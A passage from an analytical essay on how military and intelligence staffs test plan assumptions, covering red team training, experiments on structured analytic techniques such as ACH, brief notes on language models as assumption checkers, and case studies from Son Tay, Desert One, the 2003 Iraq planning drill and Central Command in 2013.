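Rank matters less in a premortem because the leader has already announced that the plan failed. A lieutenant who names a cause is following instructions, but the same remark in an ordinary meeting could sound disloyal. Klein has the project manager read out a reason first, which shows that admitting faults is allowed. Unsigned slips would protect junior people better, but members of a small group may recognize who wrote what.

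The last row is less clear-cut than it looks. Richard Shryock, who reviewed intelligence failures for Colby, thought a different perspective mattered more in a challenger than wide knowledge of the subject. He wanted someone who did not read every scrap of the latest intelligence. But it takes an engineer to ask how fast engineers can clear debris from the bridge, and another to judge the answer. When the plan's authors are the only experts, a premortem followed by a few naive questions from outsiders is probably the best a staff can do.

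### The Army's red team school

The US Army began training red teams after the invasion of Iraq, when commanders were trying to understand why their planning had gone wrong. In 2004 it founded the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, whose handbook teaches the key-assumptions check. According to *Red Teaming* (Longbine, 2008), the Army defined red teaming as an independent capability to explore alternatives from the perspectives of partners, adversaries and others. The Army wanted red teams throughout the force, and within a decade many of the major joint commands had them.

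Signs of trouble appeared well before the school closed. In 2011 the Army disbanded the red team at its headquarters, which had included five Marine officers. The Marine Corps commandant, General James Amos, kept those officers as his own red team. In *Don't box in the red team* (Armed Forces Journal, 2012), their director, Lieutenant Colonel Brendan Mulvaney, criticized the school for mostly teaching students to explain foreign perspectives, since a team of fewer than a dozen generalists could not become experts on a foreign culture. He also expected ordinary staffs to adopt any tool that worked, and thought a red team's lasting value came from its independence, the commander's trust and its freedom to criticize its own side.

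Doctrine moved in his direction. A joint note of May 2016 called for red teams to be separate from the intelligence staff "organizationally, physically, and intellectually", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations*. But in October 2021 the Army withdrew the school's funding and spent the $2.5 million on other priorities, according to a Forbes report cited in Oren's *Maximize Your Returns* (2026). No other institution took over the school's role. In September 2024 Oren counted 235 red team positions in the active Army, National Guard and Reserve, which together have nearly a million soldiers.

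Alexandra Gerber, who served on Central Command's red team in 2012 and 2013, argues for reviving the practice in a different form. In *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, Gerber (2026) proposes teaching every planner to test assumptions, starting with a module as short as two hours. Only commands that continuously plan for major wars, such as those for Europe and the Indo-Pacific, would have permanent red teams, while others could call in outside reviewers. Every plan review would include a compulsory audit of the plan's assumptions, and forecasts would show when an assumption needed another look. Gerber doesn't think wargames can replace this, since a plan can do well against a simulated enemy and still depend on an ally's army that won't fight.

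Oren wants trained red team members in divisions, brigades and even battalions, taking part throughout the planning. The Army could do this cheaply by adding the qualification to existing posts. Oren's proposal conflicts with Mulvaney's emphasis on independence, because a battalion officer who helps write a plan will find it hard to attack it, especially if the battalion commander writes the officer's performance report. The Defense Science Board recognized that a red team loses its independence if it is too close to the planners and becomes just another outside critic if it is too far from them.

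The evidence that trained red teams improve results is weak. Oren's examples include the deception plan for the Normandy landings and the 1989 invasion of Panama, which both succeeded long before the Army's red-teaming school existed. They show that understanding the enemy helps, but not that the Army needs a school for it. Longbine compared two successful campaigns with the Iraq war. He already knew the outcomes when he chose these cases, so he ran a similar risk of finding good red teaming wherever things had gone well.

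### Delay and damaged cooperation

Planners under deadline object that a red team slows them down. Gerber replies that a false assumption is much easier to correct if it is discovered in the briefing room than in the field, where correcting it can take months or years. This is convincing for a war plan that a command revises over several years, but less so for a battalion with 24 hours, where every hour spent answering critics leaves subordinates one less to prepare. Gerber also overlooks the time spent answering red-team objections that turn out to be wrong. Oren, who strongly favors red teams, concedes that they may lengthen planning.

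Others fear that constant challenge will damage cooperation. Gerber answers that a red team supports commanders by testing the plan's logic, so that their confidence in it is justified. But people don't always experience challenge as support. At Ames, Mark's argumentative style caused conflicts that his deputy had to settle, and when Mark left, many people said the center could not survive another director like him.

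In 1976 the CIA had outside experts, known as B Teams, challenge its own analysts on three questions about Soviet forces. The teams on air defense and missile accuracy worked constructively with the analysts. The team on Soviet objectives, led by the historian Richard Pipes, wrote a long polemic intended to discredit the analysts, and somebody leaked it. All three exercises used outsiders, so outside criticism alone can't explain the hostility. The narrower questions probably helped the other two teams cooperate, because measurements can settle an argument about a missile's accuracy more easily than one about a government's aims. A commander worried about cooperation could therefore give a red team specific questions and keep its findings confidential.

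Planners also complain that red teams find problems and nothing changes, as happened at Central Command in 2013. Gerber agrees but blames the process, which let staffs treat the findings as optional. Intelligence agencies already have to state their core assumptions, present credible alternatives and record why they rejected them. Gerber would also make planners explain in writing why they rejected a red team's objections, and would require someone to present the team's findings to the commander. Planners could still reject a good objection, but they would have to do so under their own names.

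## What experiments and document reviews show about structured analysis

American intelligence analysts had to use structured analytic techniques, which include the key-assumptions check, before anyone had properly tested most of them. Congress required the techniques in a 2004 law, after the September 11 attacks and the intelligence failures over Iraq. Five years later, Heuer observed that no part of the intelligence community had the authority or the money to test them systematically. Researchers have since run some tests but disagree about the results, partly because they measure different things.

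### What counts as success

Suppose an analyst forecasts that the river in the flood plan will reach the road at 1800. A structured technique could make that forecast more accurate. It could improve the analyst's reasoning without changing the forecast, for instance by drawing attention to the dam upstream. Or it could make the written report clearer, so that a reader who has just heard about the dam knows to distrust the forecast.

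Clearer reasoning doesn't guarantee more accurate judgments. A report can list every premise clearly and still get the timing of an event wrong. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman point out in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* that the official American standards for analysis assume that good reasoning leads to more accurate judgments. The standards also assume that people can apply them consistently and that they cover the main elements of good reasoning.

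Heuer argued in 2009 that researchers should look at the quality of the analysis rather than its accuracy, because circumstances change after a forecast and it is hard to say whether a probability was accurate. A single 70 percent forecast isn't wrong just because the event doesn't happen. But if an analyst makes a hundred such forecasts, about seventy of the events should happen, so researchers can measure accuracy if they have enough forecasts. A commander deciding whether to send a second lift also needs the right time, however good the reasoning behind it.

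The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) favors judging methods by both their scientific plausibility and their performance in conditions close to those analysts face. Few of the studies below were conducted in such conditions.

### RAND's review of 63 documents

Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017) read three sets of finished intelligence papers for the RAND study *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*. They noted which ones used structured techniques and compared them against the official standards.

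| Sample | Papers | Used a structured technique |
|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments from two weeks in July 2014 | 29 | 6 |
| Papers from the National Intelligence Council, which draws on all the agencies, July 2014 | 14 | 4 |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers on four topics, 2013 | 20 | 8 |

Only one of the 63 papers, a CIA assessment, rested on an assumptions check. The assessment identified four assumptions behind a widely shared judgment, tested each with much the same questions as the CIA's primer, and noted what information was missing. For each assumption, an appendix gave the level of confidence in it, the dissenting views, and how much the conclusion depended on it.

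Artner and colleagues thought this worked well because it let the writers discuss a range of plausible outcomes in a volatile situation. They doubted it would suit a non-specialist senior official who wanted a single most likely outcome. They also found a National Intelligence Council memo that badly needed such a check because it relied on a crucial assumption they considered open to challenge. Many of the council's papers listed their key assumptions at the start but offered no alternative hypotheses.

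Across the samples, papers without structured techniques tended to predict one outcome, in which current trends continued. Those with structured techniques covered a broader range of outcomes. They also separated assumptions from judgments somewhat better, and this difference was clearest in papers that used an assumptions check. Otherwise the two groups were fairly similar, and some of the best papers used no structured technique.

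The finding about the range of outcomes is less impressive than it sounds, because ten of the 18 papers that used structured techniques used alternative scenarios, which almost by definition involve discussing several outcomes. Still, the review suggests that the techniques change documents in the intended way. This has some value, because a policymaker who read in July 1990 that a forecast depended on Iraq's need to recover from war could at least have questioned that assumption.

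But the review can't show that the techniques made judgments more accurate, because Artner and colleagues did not try to measure accuracy. The sample was small, and they rated the papers on their own opinions, knowing which ones had used a technique. Analysts who choose to use a technique may also be more careful to begin with. Artner and colleagues presented the work as a pilot for a much larger study, but the intelligence community did not fund a continuation.

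### Testing analysis of competing hypotheses

Most experiments have tested a different technique, analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Analysts using ACH list the possible explanations, rate how consistent each piece of evidence is with each explanation, and favor the one with the least evidence against it.

In analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), analysts rate how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis, from −2 ("highly inconsistent") to 2 ("highly consistent"), but only the negative ratings count toward the result. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives an example in which four pieces of evidence strongly support hypothesis A and a fifth strongly contradicts it, for ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2. Hypothesis B is almost unrelated to the evidence and gets 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. ACH ranks B as more likely because its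 score is −1 and A's is −2.

To test analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), Mandel and colleagues randomly divided 50 British intelligence analysts from the same training program into two groups. One group had just learned ACH and had to use it. The other learned it after the experiment and could use any method. The analysts had to judge which of four tribes a detainee came from. They read each tribe's share of the region's population (5, 20, 30 and 45 percent) and the percentage of its members who had each of twelve features. For example, 10 percent of members were under forty in two of the tribes, and 90 percent in the other two. The analysts then learned which features the detainee had.

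Probability theory gives an answer to this puzzle if the features are independent within each tribe. The detainee's chances of belonging to each tribe, from the smallest to the largest, are 8, 15, 46 and 31 percent. The researchers could therefore measure how far each analyst's estimates were from the correct figures.

| Measure | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |
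| Sum of the four probabilities, which should be 100% | 177% | 154% |
| Correlation between the analyst's ranking of the tribes and the correct one | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Correlation between how useful the analyst rated each feature and how useful it was | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Random numbers would have given an average error of 33 points, so both groups did better than chance, though not by much. The group without ACH made slightly smaller errors, but with 25 people in each group, the difference could easily be luck. The results are compatible with anything from ACH reducing the error by 2 points to increasing it by 11.

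The last row shows that analysts who used ACH were much better at recognizing which features were informative, but this didn't make their answers more accurate. In the other group, those who recognized the informative features tended to give better answers. This is probably because ACH makes people examine the evidence carefully but then combine it badly. It ignores support for a hypothesis and has no step to account for one tribe being nine times as large as another. The National Research Council had already objected that ACH gives no weight to how plausible each hypothesis was before the evidence came in.

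The puzzle was also unlike most intelligence work. Analysts seldom know what percentage of a group has some feature, and they often work together. These participants worked alone and were new to the job, with an average of 14 months' experience. Both groups ranked the tribes so poorly that the experiment had little chance of detecting a difference between the groups. The experiment is decent evidence that ACH doesn't help beginners calculate probabilities, but much weaker evidence about whether it helps a team sort through contradictory reports.

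Simple arithmetic helped far more than the technique did. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's four probabilities as little as possible to make them add up to 100 percent. For instance, 20, 30, 40 and 30 become 15, 25, 35 and 25. This cut the average error by 35 percent. Averaging the adjusted figures of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61 percent, and most of the benefit of averaging came from the first two or three people. A staff estimating how likely its premises are to fail could likewise ask three officers separately and average their estimates.

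Earlier experiments on similar techniques gave mixed results. Artner and colleagues describe two trials of structured hypothesis testing among analysts at military intelligence centers, published by the Joint Military Intelligence College in 2000. Accuracy improved markedly in one and hardly at all in the other. In a 2004 experiment by the Mitre Corporation, analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes, but only among people who were not intelligence professionals. Karvetski and Mandel (2020) used more realistic material in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, giving 227 participants evidence from sources of varying reliability. ACH still lacks good experimental support.

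### Fixed steps or a looser structure

The results may be weak partly because most techniques prescribe a fixed sequence of steps, which may not match how people think through a problem. Stromer-Galley, Rossini and colleagues (2018) developed a more flexible approach called TRACE and reported that a light structure worked better than a rigid one.

In a later experiment, the team compared people who reasoned unaided, people who followed the steps of a typical technique in order, and people who used TRACE. The participants were American graduates hired through an online marketplace for small jobs. They worked on fictional cases, and graders scored their reasoning. TRACE users reasoned better than both other groups.

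The study measured reasoning rather than accuracy, its participants were not analysts, and the team was testing its own invention. Still, the finding fits a warning from Artner and colleagues that structured techniques are unlikely to help once they become box-checking exercises. A group running a key-assumptions check might therefore treat the four steps as a guide. If challenging one premise reveals an unlisted one, the group should go back and add it.

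### Coulthart's review of twelve techniques

In his dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, Stephen Coulthart evaluated twelve core techniques using a random sample of more than 2,000 studies. He found moderate to strong evidence for three: ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. The key-assumptions check was not among them, which may only mean that few people had studied it.

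In a 2017 article, Coulthart wrote that analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) had "a highly credible evidence base", a claim that is hard to reconcile with the experiments. Mandel and colleagues rejected it because the existing studies were small, often lacked a suitable comparison group, and almost never measured accuracy. Their case is stronger than Coulthart's, particularly since their own experiment did measure accuracy. Coulthart's favorable verdict on devil's advocacy is easier to accept, although sincere dissenters did better than appointed ones in Nemeth's experiments.

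Coulthart also concluded that working face to face makes groups less creative, that conflict tends to improve analysis, and that weighing the evidence seems to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis. An experiment with 21 graduate students supported the conclusions about creativity and weighing evidence. The conclusion about weighing evidence counts against ACH, which is largely a search for evidence against each hypothesis. The one about creativity supports having everyone write down assumptions in silence before the group discusses them.

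He also surveyed 80 analysts at one American intelligence agency, and a third said they never used structured techniques. Analysts were more likely to use them if they had received training and thought the techniques were valuable. Time pressure made no detectable difference. This is surprising, because almost everyone RAND interviewed said that many analysts find the techniques too time-consuming. Perhaps people say they have no time for a procedure when they don't expect it to help. With only 80 analysts, the survey could also have missed a modest effect of time pressure.

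### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to test the key-assumptions check directly. Artner and colleagues found little or no evidence on whether any particular technique reduces the errors it is meant to reduce.

In auditing experiments, auditors who were asked to evaluate the weaknesses of a checking procedure before calculating its results trusted it less than auditors who were not asked. The same request made no difference to graduate students of auditing, presumably because they didn't know enough about what makes such a procedure unreliable. Similarly, asking "What could undermine this premise?" in a key-assumptions check may be useful only if someone in the room can answer.

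A direct test would not be very difficult. Researchers could give each of forty small teams of analysts a file containing a forecast and the evidence for it. Half the files would include a false premise and a clue that it was false, such as a liaison officer's remark about a dam. Half the teams with each kind of file would spend an hour on a key-assumptions check, and the others would spend the hour however they liked. The researchers would then count how many teams found the false premise and how many rejected a sound forecast. They would need both counts because a team that doubted everything would catch every false premise but also reject every sound forecast, which would make it useless to a commander.

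### Whether a plausible technique can be presumed to work

Without such tests, supporters often argue that a technique is plausible. Artner and colleagues quote Heuer and his co-author Randolph Pherson, who argued that a technique has "face validity" if it is designed to counter a proven problem in human thinking and appears to succeed. IrregularChat Wiki makes this kind of case for the key-assumptions check, listing five biases and how the check counters each one. For example, the check counters the bias toward expecting no change by having people state the assumption that "the current situation will continue" so they can question it.

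This is a good reason to try a technique, but not to assume that it works. It works only if the bias is present and the technique reduces it without introducing another error of similar size. ACH was designed to counter confirmation bias, but it didn't reduce that bias among the professionals in the Mitre experiment. The British analysts who used it became better at judging evidence, but their answers were no more accurate.

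A key-assumptions check could do harm if analysts are already too cautious. Mandel and colleagues cite earlier research in which intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts were underconfident. For example, if analysts give a 70 percent chance to events that happen 85 percent of the time, and an hour spent listing what could go wrong lowers their figure to 60 percent, their error grows from 15 points to 25. If they had started at 85 percent for events that happen 70 percent of the time, the same ten-point drop would have reduced their error from 15 points to 5. Even if the technique seems plausible, whether it improves accuracy depends on whether the analysts using it are underconfident or overconfident.

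Cognitive scientists who criticize structured techniques say there is no evidence that the techniques reduce bias, and that some may add new biases. Practitioners often value them anyway, though many doubt that they can replace expertise and intuition. In *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, Gustafson argues that the techniques make analysts explain their reasoning, question their assumptions and consider alternatives systematically. Borg (2022), whose doctoral thesis Gustafson supervised, asked analysts about their experience combining several techniques. They reported more rigorous analysis and a better grasp of uncertainty, and the effects lasted for years after their training.

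Analysts' own reports are weak evidence of accuracy, because people can feel more rigorous without being right more often. But Borg rightly complains that most of the research covers only Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). The worst flaw in ACH is its scoring rule, which the key-assumptions check doesn't have, so the British experiment doesn't show that listing assumptions is unhelpful.

The two sides also disagree about whether the techniques are meant to show readers what a judgment depends on or to make judgments more accurate. A written list of assumptions takes only an hour or two and achieves much of the first aim, but nobody has shown that it helps with the second. So a staff has good reason to run the check, but it shouldn't become more confident in a plan merely because it did.

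### Language models as assumption checkers

Structured techniques take time and work best in teams, but language models could do some of the work with less time and fewer people. *LLM SATs FTW* (Roberts, 2025) describes programs that use a model to run several techniques, including analysis of competing hypotheses and the key-assumptions check. Roberts, who teaches cybersecurity at Utah State University, argues that such a system only has to be better than the best human available. That standard is reasonable for an analyst who works alone and would otherwise skip the check.

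He tested the key-assumptions check in the GPT-4 trial on the report about North Korean IT workers. Besides the missed evidence, another problem is that the assumptions listed on his slides look more like the report's main findings than the premises behind them. One example says the document "assumes" that the workers use false identities and front companies to infiltrate Western businesses, and another that Chinese front companies help them. An analyst would want to know, for instance, whether the report assumes that everyone using the same address works for the same group, or that the companies that discovered such workers are typical of those that hired them.

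The trial was a demonstration, so it didn't measure how many important assumptions GPT-4 missed or compare its list with an analyst's. GPT-4 is also an old model, so its list is weak evidence of what current models would find.

Chang, Srinivasan and Palani (2026) studied how language models could help people examine the assumptions behind a decision. They began with five professional decision-makers, who found that it took a long time to get a model to understand their goals and that its answers lacked grounding in evidence. Five people are too few to show how common these problems are. The problem with goals seems likely to persist even as models improve, since a model can't tell which assumptions a decision depends on if it doesn't know what the user is trying to decide. In the flood plan, for example, the number of beds in the shelter matters far more to the official who has to house people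 for a week than to the commander who has to get everyone out by 1800.

A fair test of a model would use new or fictional reports. Given the original profile of the Washington sniper, a model might flag the white van as an assumption only because its training data included the outcome of the case. Researchers could instead use the files from the proposed experiment with analysts, and compare a team working alone, a model working alone, and a team that writes its own list before seeing the model's. The team would write first because people who start from a long list of assumptions may not look for ones it leaves out.

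## Five cases: what the checks found, what they missed and what was ignored

Arguments about these techniques often rest on famous failures because there have been few experiments. In the five cases below, planners rehearsed, heard from critics or did both, and still failed. These cases show how a check can go wrong, but not how often checks succeed.

Suppose staffs check 200 plans, find a serious fault in 60 and correct 50 of those faults. The 50 corrected plans are carried out without incident, and nobody writes a book about them. Six of the ten uncorrected plans end in disaster, and each leads to an inquiry. Someone who read all six inquiries might conclude that commanders always ignore warnings, although these staffs corrected 50 of the 60 faults they found.

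Hindsight adds to the problem. In an essay reprinted in Bruce's *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (2016), Davis points out that critics who know how events turned out overrate how well they would have judged the evidence. Records written before the event are therefore better evidence than later recollections.

### Son Tay, 1970

In the spring of 1970, American analysts identified a prison camp at Son Tay, 23 miles from Hanoi. One clue was rocks arranged in the shape of a K, a code asking for rescue. Analysts first thought the camp held six Americans, then 50, then 70, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Into Son Tay*. On July 10, the Joint Chiefs of Staff approved the concept of a raid, but operational and political obstacles delayed the raid until November.

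The plan was to land 56 Special Forces soldiers by helicopter, free the prisoners and leave before enemy reinforcements could arrive. The planners named surprise, speed and simplicity as the plan's essentials in a declassified briefing, the Department of Defense's *Son Tay Raid*. In Florida, the soldiers practiced well over a hundred times on a mock-up of the camp.

The rehearsals proved useful early on November 21, when one helicopter landed the ground commander and his group at the wrong compound, 400 meters away, where they ran into a firefight. The others switched to a contingency plan they had practiced. The whole force left after 27 minutes, and no American died.

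But there were no prisoners in the camp. Barnett (2015) writes in *The Son Tay Raid, need for special operations forces* that North Vietnam had moved them in mid-July, just as the Joint Chiefs were approving the concept. Rehearsal could not reveal this, because the mock-up in Florida reproduced the camp as the planners understood it.

The planners did get a warning, but very late. An editors' note to Kissinger's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* summarizes an account by George Carver of the CIA. On November 20, the day of the raid in Washington time, the CIA had indications that the prisoners had moved. Photographs from November 6 also showed unexplained changes in the camp's vegetation. Carver immediately contacted Brigadier General Donald Blackburn, who had helped start the project, and Blackburn replied that the raid was "then in train". Three days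 later, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told Carver that he had seen the same information and decided to proceed.

Carver wrote this two weeks after the raid, in a memorandum on the CIA's part in it, so he had some reason to put the agency's warning on record. Still, his account is much more plausible than the one the columnist Jack Anderson gave in 1982. Anderson alleged that the Pentagon knew the camp was empty and went ahead to show the North Vietnamese how vulnerable they were. His sources were two Air Force personnel who said that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, knew of the prisoners' move. NSA's *Son Tay* (2018) disputes this. The agency was defending its own record, but Carver's account also suggests there was doubt about whether the camp still held prisoners, rather than knowledge that it was empty.

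The main error was a false premise, and the warning about it failed to stop the raid. Laird's decision was not foolish, because the signs were ambiguous, prisoners were dying in captivity, and suitable moonlight came on only a few nights each month. The raid also had some unintended benefits. The Vietnam War Commemoration's *Raid on Son Tay Prison* notes that Hanoi moved its American prisoners to more central locations afterward.

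The raid also had a decision point, at which the President made the final choice to go or not, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Son Tay Raid*. But the plan seems to have lacked a condition tying his choice to the premise, such as "Cancel unless a photograph from the past week shows prisoners in the yard." Such a rule would have required somebody to look into the vegetation in the first half of November, when there was still time to send another aircraft.

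### Iran, 1980

In April 1980, the United States tried to rescue more than fifty Americans held in Tehran. Eight helicopters were to fly from an aircraft carrier to a site in the Iranian desert called Desert One, meet transport planes carrying fuel and soldiers, and take the soldiers to a hiding place near the city. The assault would follow the next night. The planners had decided that the mission needed at least six working helicopters at Desert One.

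One crew abandoned its helicopter in the desert after a warning light indicated a possible crack in a rotor blade. Another turned back in a cloud of dust. A third helicopter reached Desert One with a hydraulic failure, which left five working helicopters, and the commanders called off the mission. As the force prepared to leave, a helicopter hit a transport plane and eight men died.

Admiral James Holloway then led a review by six senior officers. They included Leroy Manor, who had commanded the Son Tay raid, and Samuel Wilson, who in 1975 had proposed a devil's advocate for important intelligence papers. The group found that the parts of the force had trained largely at separate sites to preserve secrecy and had never held a full rehearsal together.

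This meant that nobody had tested how the parts of the operation would work together. At Desert One, men from different services had to work in darkness, noise and blowing dust, and some helicopter pilots did not know who was giving them orders. A unit can practice its own job for months without discovering this kind of confusion, but a full rehearsal at a desert site would very likely have exposed it in one night.

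The dust is a harder case because the plan's weather annex mentioned it, but the helicopter pilots had not seen that information. Secrecy rules also kept them from talking directly to the weather officers. The pilot who turned back didn't know that the sky was clear at Desert One, and he later told the reviewers that he would have continued if he had known. The force would then have had six helicopters.

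A rehearsal in clear air would not have produced a dust cloud, but a walk-through might have led someone to ask what a pilot does if he can't see and who tells him about the weather ahead. The reviewers thought an outside group should have tested the plan. The Joint Chiefs had reviewed it themselves, with little help from their staffs, again because of secrecy. With hindsight, the reviewers would also have sent at least ten helicopters.

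So the main error was poor coordination, made worse by an assumption about how many helicopters would break down and by information that stayed in an annex. The reviewers did not conclude that the mission had been hopeless, but one more helicopter would not have guaranteed success in Tehran.

### Iraq: the "Rock Drill" of February 2003

Early in 2003, the Defense Department set up the Office of Reconstruction and Humanitarian Assistance (ORHA), headed by retired lieutenant general Jay Garner, to manage Iraq after an invasion. His staff prepared for refugees, hunger, disease and burning oil fields. They also planned to keep the Iraqi government running. At each ministry, a team would replace the top officials of Saddam Hussein's party and work with the "last Iraqi standing", the most senior technical expert left.

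On February 21 and 22, Garner gathered several hundred people at the National Defense University in Washington to examine the plan. The meeting, 26 days before the invasion, was the first to include all the military and civilian agencies involved. According to *After Saddam* (2008), RAND's history of the occupation and the planning for it, the meeting was meant to settle responsibilities and timetables and expose shortcomings. Garner said he called it a rock drill because "you turn over all the rocks."

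#### Was there a plan to rehearse?

At the meeting, ORHA's officials briefed their assumptions, needs, targets and "showstoppers", and the audience commented. This had little in common with a ROC drill, since nobody walked across a map while a director called out the time. One participant told RAND that the meeting was a "BOGSAT", military slang for a bunch of guys sitting around a table.

Major General Albert Whitley, a British officer, attended as the deputy responsible for postwar planning under Lieutenant General David McKiernan, who commanded the invasion's ground forces. In *Statement by Major General Albert Whitley*, his evidence to Britain's official inquiry into the war, he objected that a rock drill is a complete rehearsal "which assumes there is a plan – there was not." He recalled that American departments instead described how they would rewrite children's history books and set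 up an Iraqi version of the mortgage company Fannie Mae.

The conference slides partly support him. ORHA's briefing, *Inter-Agency Rehearsal and Planning Conference* (2003), listed ten people for all of civil administration, with three more identified. The office estimated that this work would need between $425 million and $1.1 billion for the first six months, and it had no money for it. Yet its target was for every ministry to be working properly within 360 days, under full Iraqi control or ready for handover.

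These are goals and a list of needs. A staff could not have turned them into a synchronization matrix, because most rows would have had no unit in them. According to the Iraq Inquiry (2016), the British embassy reported at the time that planning was "at a very rudimentary stage", although humanitarian work was further along.

Garner's meeting was still useful because it found many faults. It was closer to a murder board than to a rehearsal.

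#### What the meeting found

Security was the first showstopper. According to the official notes, "current force packages are inadequate" even for securing the major cities, let alone for policing them. George Ward, who ran ORHA's humanitarian work, asked how he was supposed to protect aid convoys. An officer from Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, told him to hire warlords. Ward knew that Afghanistan had warlords for hire but Iraq did not, and he concluded that the effort would fail.

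Central Command's representatives also said that the military's job was to defeat Iraq's forces and remove Saddam. It would not provide security afterward, and nobody could say who would. A Justice Department official proposed sending 5,000 international police advisers, but no one planned for them. The notes recorded a risk of civil unrest large enough to defeat the whole strategy.

The second showstopper was money. Participants also asked what kind of government Iraq was going to have and got no clear answer.

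Garner found out by chance about a year-long State Department study of postwar Iraq that nobody had mentioned to him. He noticed Thomas Warrick asking good questions, learned that Warrick had led the study, and hired him on the spot. Within days, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told Garner to remove Warrick and said the decision had come from too high a level to overturn.

#### What it missed

The meeting spent much of its time on who would advise each of 23 ministries. Like the war planners, ORHA took for granted that Iraq's institutions would survive the invasion. The Foreign Office shared this assumption, and three days after the meeting it told Prime Minister Tony Blair that it saw no reason why the Iraqi civil service should not continue to function.

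Looters then destroyed the headquarters of 17 of the 23 ministries. Garner had expected looting, but he had not expected it to leave the buildings unusable. His advisers had to walk the streets of Baghdad asking whether anyone knew people who had worked in the ministries.

The people at the meeting had just heard that nobody would guard the ministries. A key-assumptions check might have connected this to the assumption that the ministries would keep working. If the staff had listed that assumption and asked what it depended on, one answer would have been that somebody guarded the ministries.

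It also failed to reveal a conflict with the war plan. Garner intended to start work in the southern city of Basra as soon as troops had secured it. In the second week of March, McKiernan told him that most of the force would go straight to Baghdad, which ORHA would enter only after 120 days under the military's plan. Garner had been briefing his own concept to senior officials for weeks, and no one had corrected him. A proper ROC drill could have exposed the conflict at the first move, but it would have needed a ground commander who was free to say where the troops were going. Several officers came to the actual event with orders that limited their cooperation, and some senior officials stayed away.

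#### Where the warnings went

Participants carried the findings to a surprising number of important people.

| Who carried the warning | How far it got | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| ORHA, in a "cop on the beat" briefing on the need for soldiers to act as police | At least the Deputies Committee, made up of the second-ranking national security officials | The military refused the task, and nobody else received it |
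| Garner | President George W. Bush, on March 10 | Bush approved one proposal, to employ the Iraqi army on reconstruction |
| Whitley | McKiernan, by video conference | "Nothing changed," in Whitley's words |
| The British embassy | London, late on February 24 | It arrived too late for that day's advice to Blair |
| A red team in British defense intelligence | The chiefs of staff, the Foreign Office and the Joint Intelligence Committee | The Iraq Inquiry found no evidence that Blair's office saw its papers |

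Garner met with Bush, Rumsfeld and most of the other senior officials for less than an hour. He described the gaps the drill had revealed and asked for international forces to enter Iraq quickly after Saddam fell. The one firm decision he obtained lasted only until May, when a new occupation authority replaced ORHA and disbanded the Iraqi army.

Garner also failed to secure funding. The slide about the funding gap listed one remedy, an appeal by ORHA's director to the State Department and the National Security Council. This made Garner responsible for closing the gap, but he had no money to do it with. When he told Rumsfeld that rebuilding would cost billions, Rumsfeld replied that he was "sadly mistaken" if he expected to spend even one billion. The United States appropriated nearly $50 billion over the next five years.

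In Britain, Dominick Chilcott, who had led the British delegation, checked the troop numbers against Belfast, a city of 750,000 where some 250 terrorists had kept 16 battalions busy. Basra province, which British troops would probably be responsible for, had about two million people. He concluded that organized resistance could require far more soldiers than the coalition had. According to Channel 4 News' *Iraq inquiry*, Major General Tim Cross, the British officer attached to ORHA, testified that he had told Blair "we are not ready" for what would follow the war.

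Blair later told the Iraq Inquiry that "what we anticipated, was not what we found", and cited an intelligence assessment of February 19 that warned of refugees, environmental damage and chemical or biological attacks. But the same assessment also warned that the coalition could lose popular support if it didn't restore law and order quickly. Because it listed many dangers without ranking them, readers can easily remember the ones that didn't happen.

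This also makes the decision-makers' position easier to understand. The warnings of hunger and mass flight, which came from many of the same people, turned out to be largely wrong. But the warning about security mattered most, and the drill had ranked it first. After Baghdad fell, Garner asked for guards at 30 places in the city, and Lieutenant General Wallace of V Corps replied that he didn't have enough troops for them all.

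Many of these accounts come from people who had a reason to distance themselves from the failure. The meeting notes and the embassy's report don't have that weakness, because they date from before the invasion. They show three of the four errors: a false premise about the ministries, a conflict between two plans over Basra, and a fault in security that the government knew about and left in place. With 26 days left, the government might not have been able to find enough police or soldiers, but it could have chosen a few buildings to guard or postponed the war.

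### Central Command, 2013

Ten years later, Central Command had a red team to prevent such mistakes. Gerber, who served on it, describes two assumptions in the command's plans for 2013. One was that Afghan forces would protect their government and keep the Taliban from power after the international military mission ended. The other was that President Bashar al-Assad of Syria would soon fall.

The red team disputed both, arguing that the Afghan forces might not be capable enough and that Assad could last longer than planners expected. The planners acknowledged these possibilities but struggled to put them into the plans. They had no clear way to develop a formal contingency plan unless somebody ordered one, and no incentive to complicate their work further. They also did not have to show decision-makers the alternatives.

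Assad stayed in power until December 2024. The red team was clearly right, since "soon" could not have meant eleven years. The Afghan case is less clear. The international mission ended in 2014, and the government survived, with American help, until August 2021. A planner from 2013 could argue that the assumption held for more than six years, or that it was never true without foreign support. Nobody can settle the matter, because the assumption included neither a date nor the amount of help the Afghans would receive.

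This is one participant's account, written more than a decade later by someone who wants more red teaming, and Gerber naturally chose examples in which the team was right. The description of the process is therefore more useful than the team's record. The fault was again a premise, and the red team found it. According to Gerber, nobody suppressed the criticism or thought it absurd. The planners agreed that it had merit but had no way to use it.

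### Israel, October 2023

Before the 1973 war, American and Israeli analysts assumed that Egypt would not attack until it had rebuilt its air force. Egypt instead planned to hold off Israeli aircraft with Soviet missiles. Israel's military intelligence has had a devil's advocate unit since the aftermath of that war.

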